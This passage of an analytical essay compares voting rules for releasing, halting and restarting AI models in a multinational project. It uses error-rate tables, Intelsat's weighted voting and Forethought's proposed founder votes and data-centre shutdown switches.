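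A veto in such a project may be a bargaining move instead of a warning. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council reflect national interests, while others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. Countries tend to defend both kinds by appealing to the common good, so outsiders struggle to tell them apart.

Suppose a partner with the usual error rates also vetoes 30% of the models it would otherwise approve, hoping for concessions. It then vetoes 86% of dangerous models and 44% of safe ones. Its veto is now only about twice as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, compared with four times as likely if it vetoed honestly. Its approval is still four times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. The other partners can reasonably ask for evidence they can check themselves before they treat its veto as a warning.

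### Unanimity, a single halt, or a supermajority

The partners need rules for releasing a model, halting it and restarting it. Five partners with one vote each might consider three designs. In the first, all three decisions need unanimity. In the second, release needs unanimity, any partner can halt the model, and a restart needs unanimity because it puts the model back into use. In the third, all three decisions need four of the five votes.

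The table follows a model through a release vote, one later review and, if the partners halt the model, one vote on restarting. At release, the partners rely on a report that misses 10% of dangers. Later votes are based on fresh, independent evidence, with the usual error rates. For simplicity, we assume all gain and harm comes after these votes. The last row adds a fourth design.

| Design | Safe models in use | Dangerous models in use | Value per submitted model |
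|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity for all three | 33% | 2.2% | 0.20 |
| Unanimity to release and restart, any partner can halt | 18% | 0.002% | 0.17 |
| 4 of 5 for all three | 74% | 2.0% | 0.60 |
| 4 of 5 to release and restart, 3 of 5 to halt | 73% | 0.5% | 0.67 |

Requiring unanimity for every decision blocks two thirds of safe models at release. Worse, the later review fails to halt two thirds of the dangerous models that pass the first vote. As a result, slightly more dangerous models remain in use than under the supermajority rule, even though the release rule is stricter.

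If any partner can halt a model, the partners almost never fail to halt a dangerous one, but the gridlock now occurs when they try to restart models. They halt 67% of the safe models they have released, and then fail to restart 67% of those. Repeated reviews would make this worse. The design is still the best of the four if a dangerous release does more than about 2,200 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

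A supermajority avoids most of the gridlock but misses 26% of the halts it should order. Requiring only three votes for a halt reduces this to 6% while halting very few additional safe models.

Conflicting interests widen these differences. Suppose one partner earns so much from the model that it never votes for a halt. If halting requires unanimity, the project can never halt anything. If it requires four votes, the project halts 41% of dangerous models, because the other four partners must all agree, and if it requires three, the project halts 82%. If one partner blocks every release until it gets a concession, a unanimity rule stops all releases, while a four-vote rule still allows 41% of safe ones. A partner that can halt a model alone can make a similar threat, and once it halts the model, every other partner can demand something in return for agreeing to a restart.

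### Voting rules from Intelsat

Forethought models its proposed project on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the interim agreements of 1964 based members' votes on how much they used the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States could veto these decisions but could not make them alone.

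If the members had not agreed within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them.

A falling threshold is a sensible way to end gridlock when delay is the main problem, as it was for satellites. It suits halting a dangerous model better than releasing one, where it would reward whoever waits longest. A project could require four of five votes for an immediate halt but only three if the dispute lasted two days, which would raise the share of dangerous models halted from 74% to 94%.

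Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. They may have agreed, or the smaller members may have seen little point in opposing the United States. Either way, Intelsat's history is little evidence of how such rules work in a serious conflict.

For the AI project, Forethought proposes nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes are allocated by ownership, and the United States holds 52%. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Forethought limits the other countries' say to a few decisions because it expects this to make the plan more acceptable and less bureaucratic.

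Deploying a model and releasing its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) are among the few decisions that require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of nine). The eight founders other than America hold 15% of the votes between them. All nine together have 67%, just over the two thirds required, so if even one ally disagreed, America could need votes from countries that joined later.

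The draft treaty in the same document requires only two thirds of the votes and leaves out the founders' separate consent, which could let America approve a release alone. Companies may buy some of the 23% of shares set aside for later members, but they get no votes. If they bought nearly all of those shares and the project counted only voting shares, America's 52% would become more than two thirds of the vote. Requiring six founders to agree would still stop America from acting alone.

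The rules for halting are less clear. Forethought would give the leaders of all the founding members access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, mainly to stop the United States from seizing control. If each leader can use a switch alone, one founder can halt a model that needed a supermajority for release. At the usual error rates, 87% of safe models would have at least one of nine founders wanting to stop them. Founders would probably hesitate to shut down data centres over ordinary doubts, so they would also need a way to pause a single model. Forethought's list of major decisions includes neither halting nor restarting. Unless the treaty counts a restart as a new deployment, the American majority could turn a model back on after another founder had shut it down.
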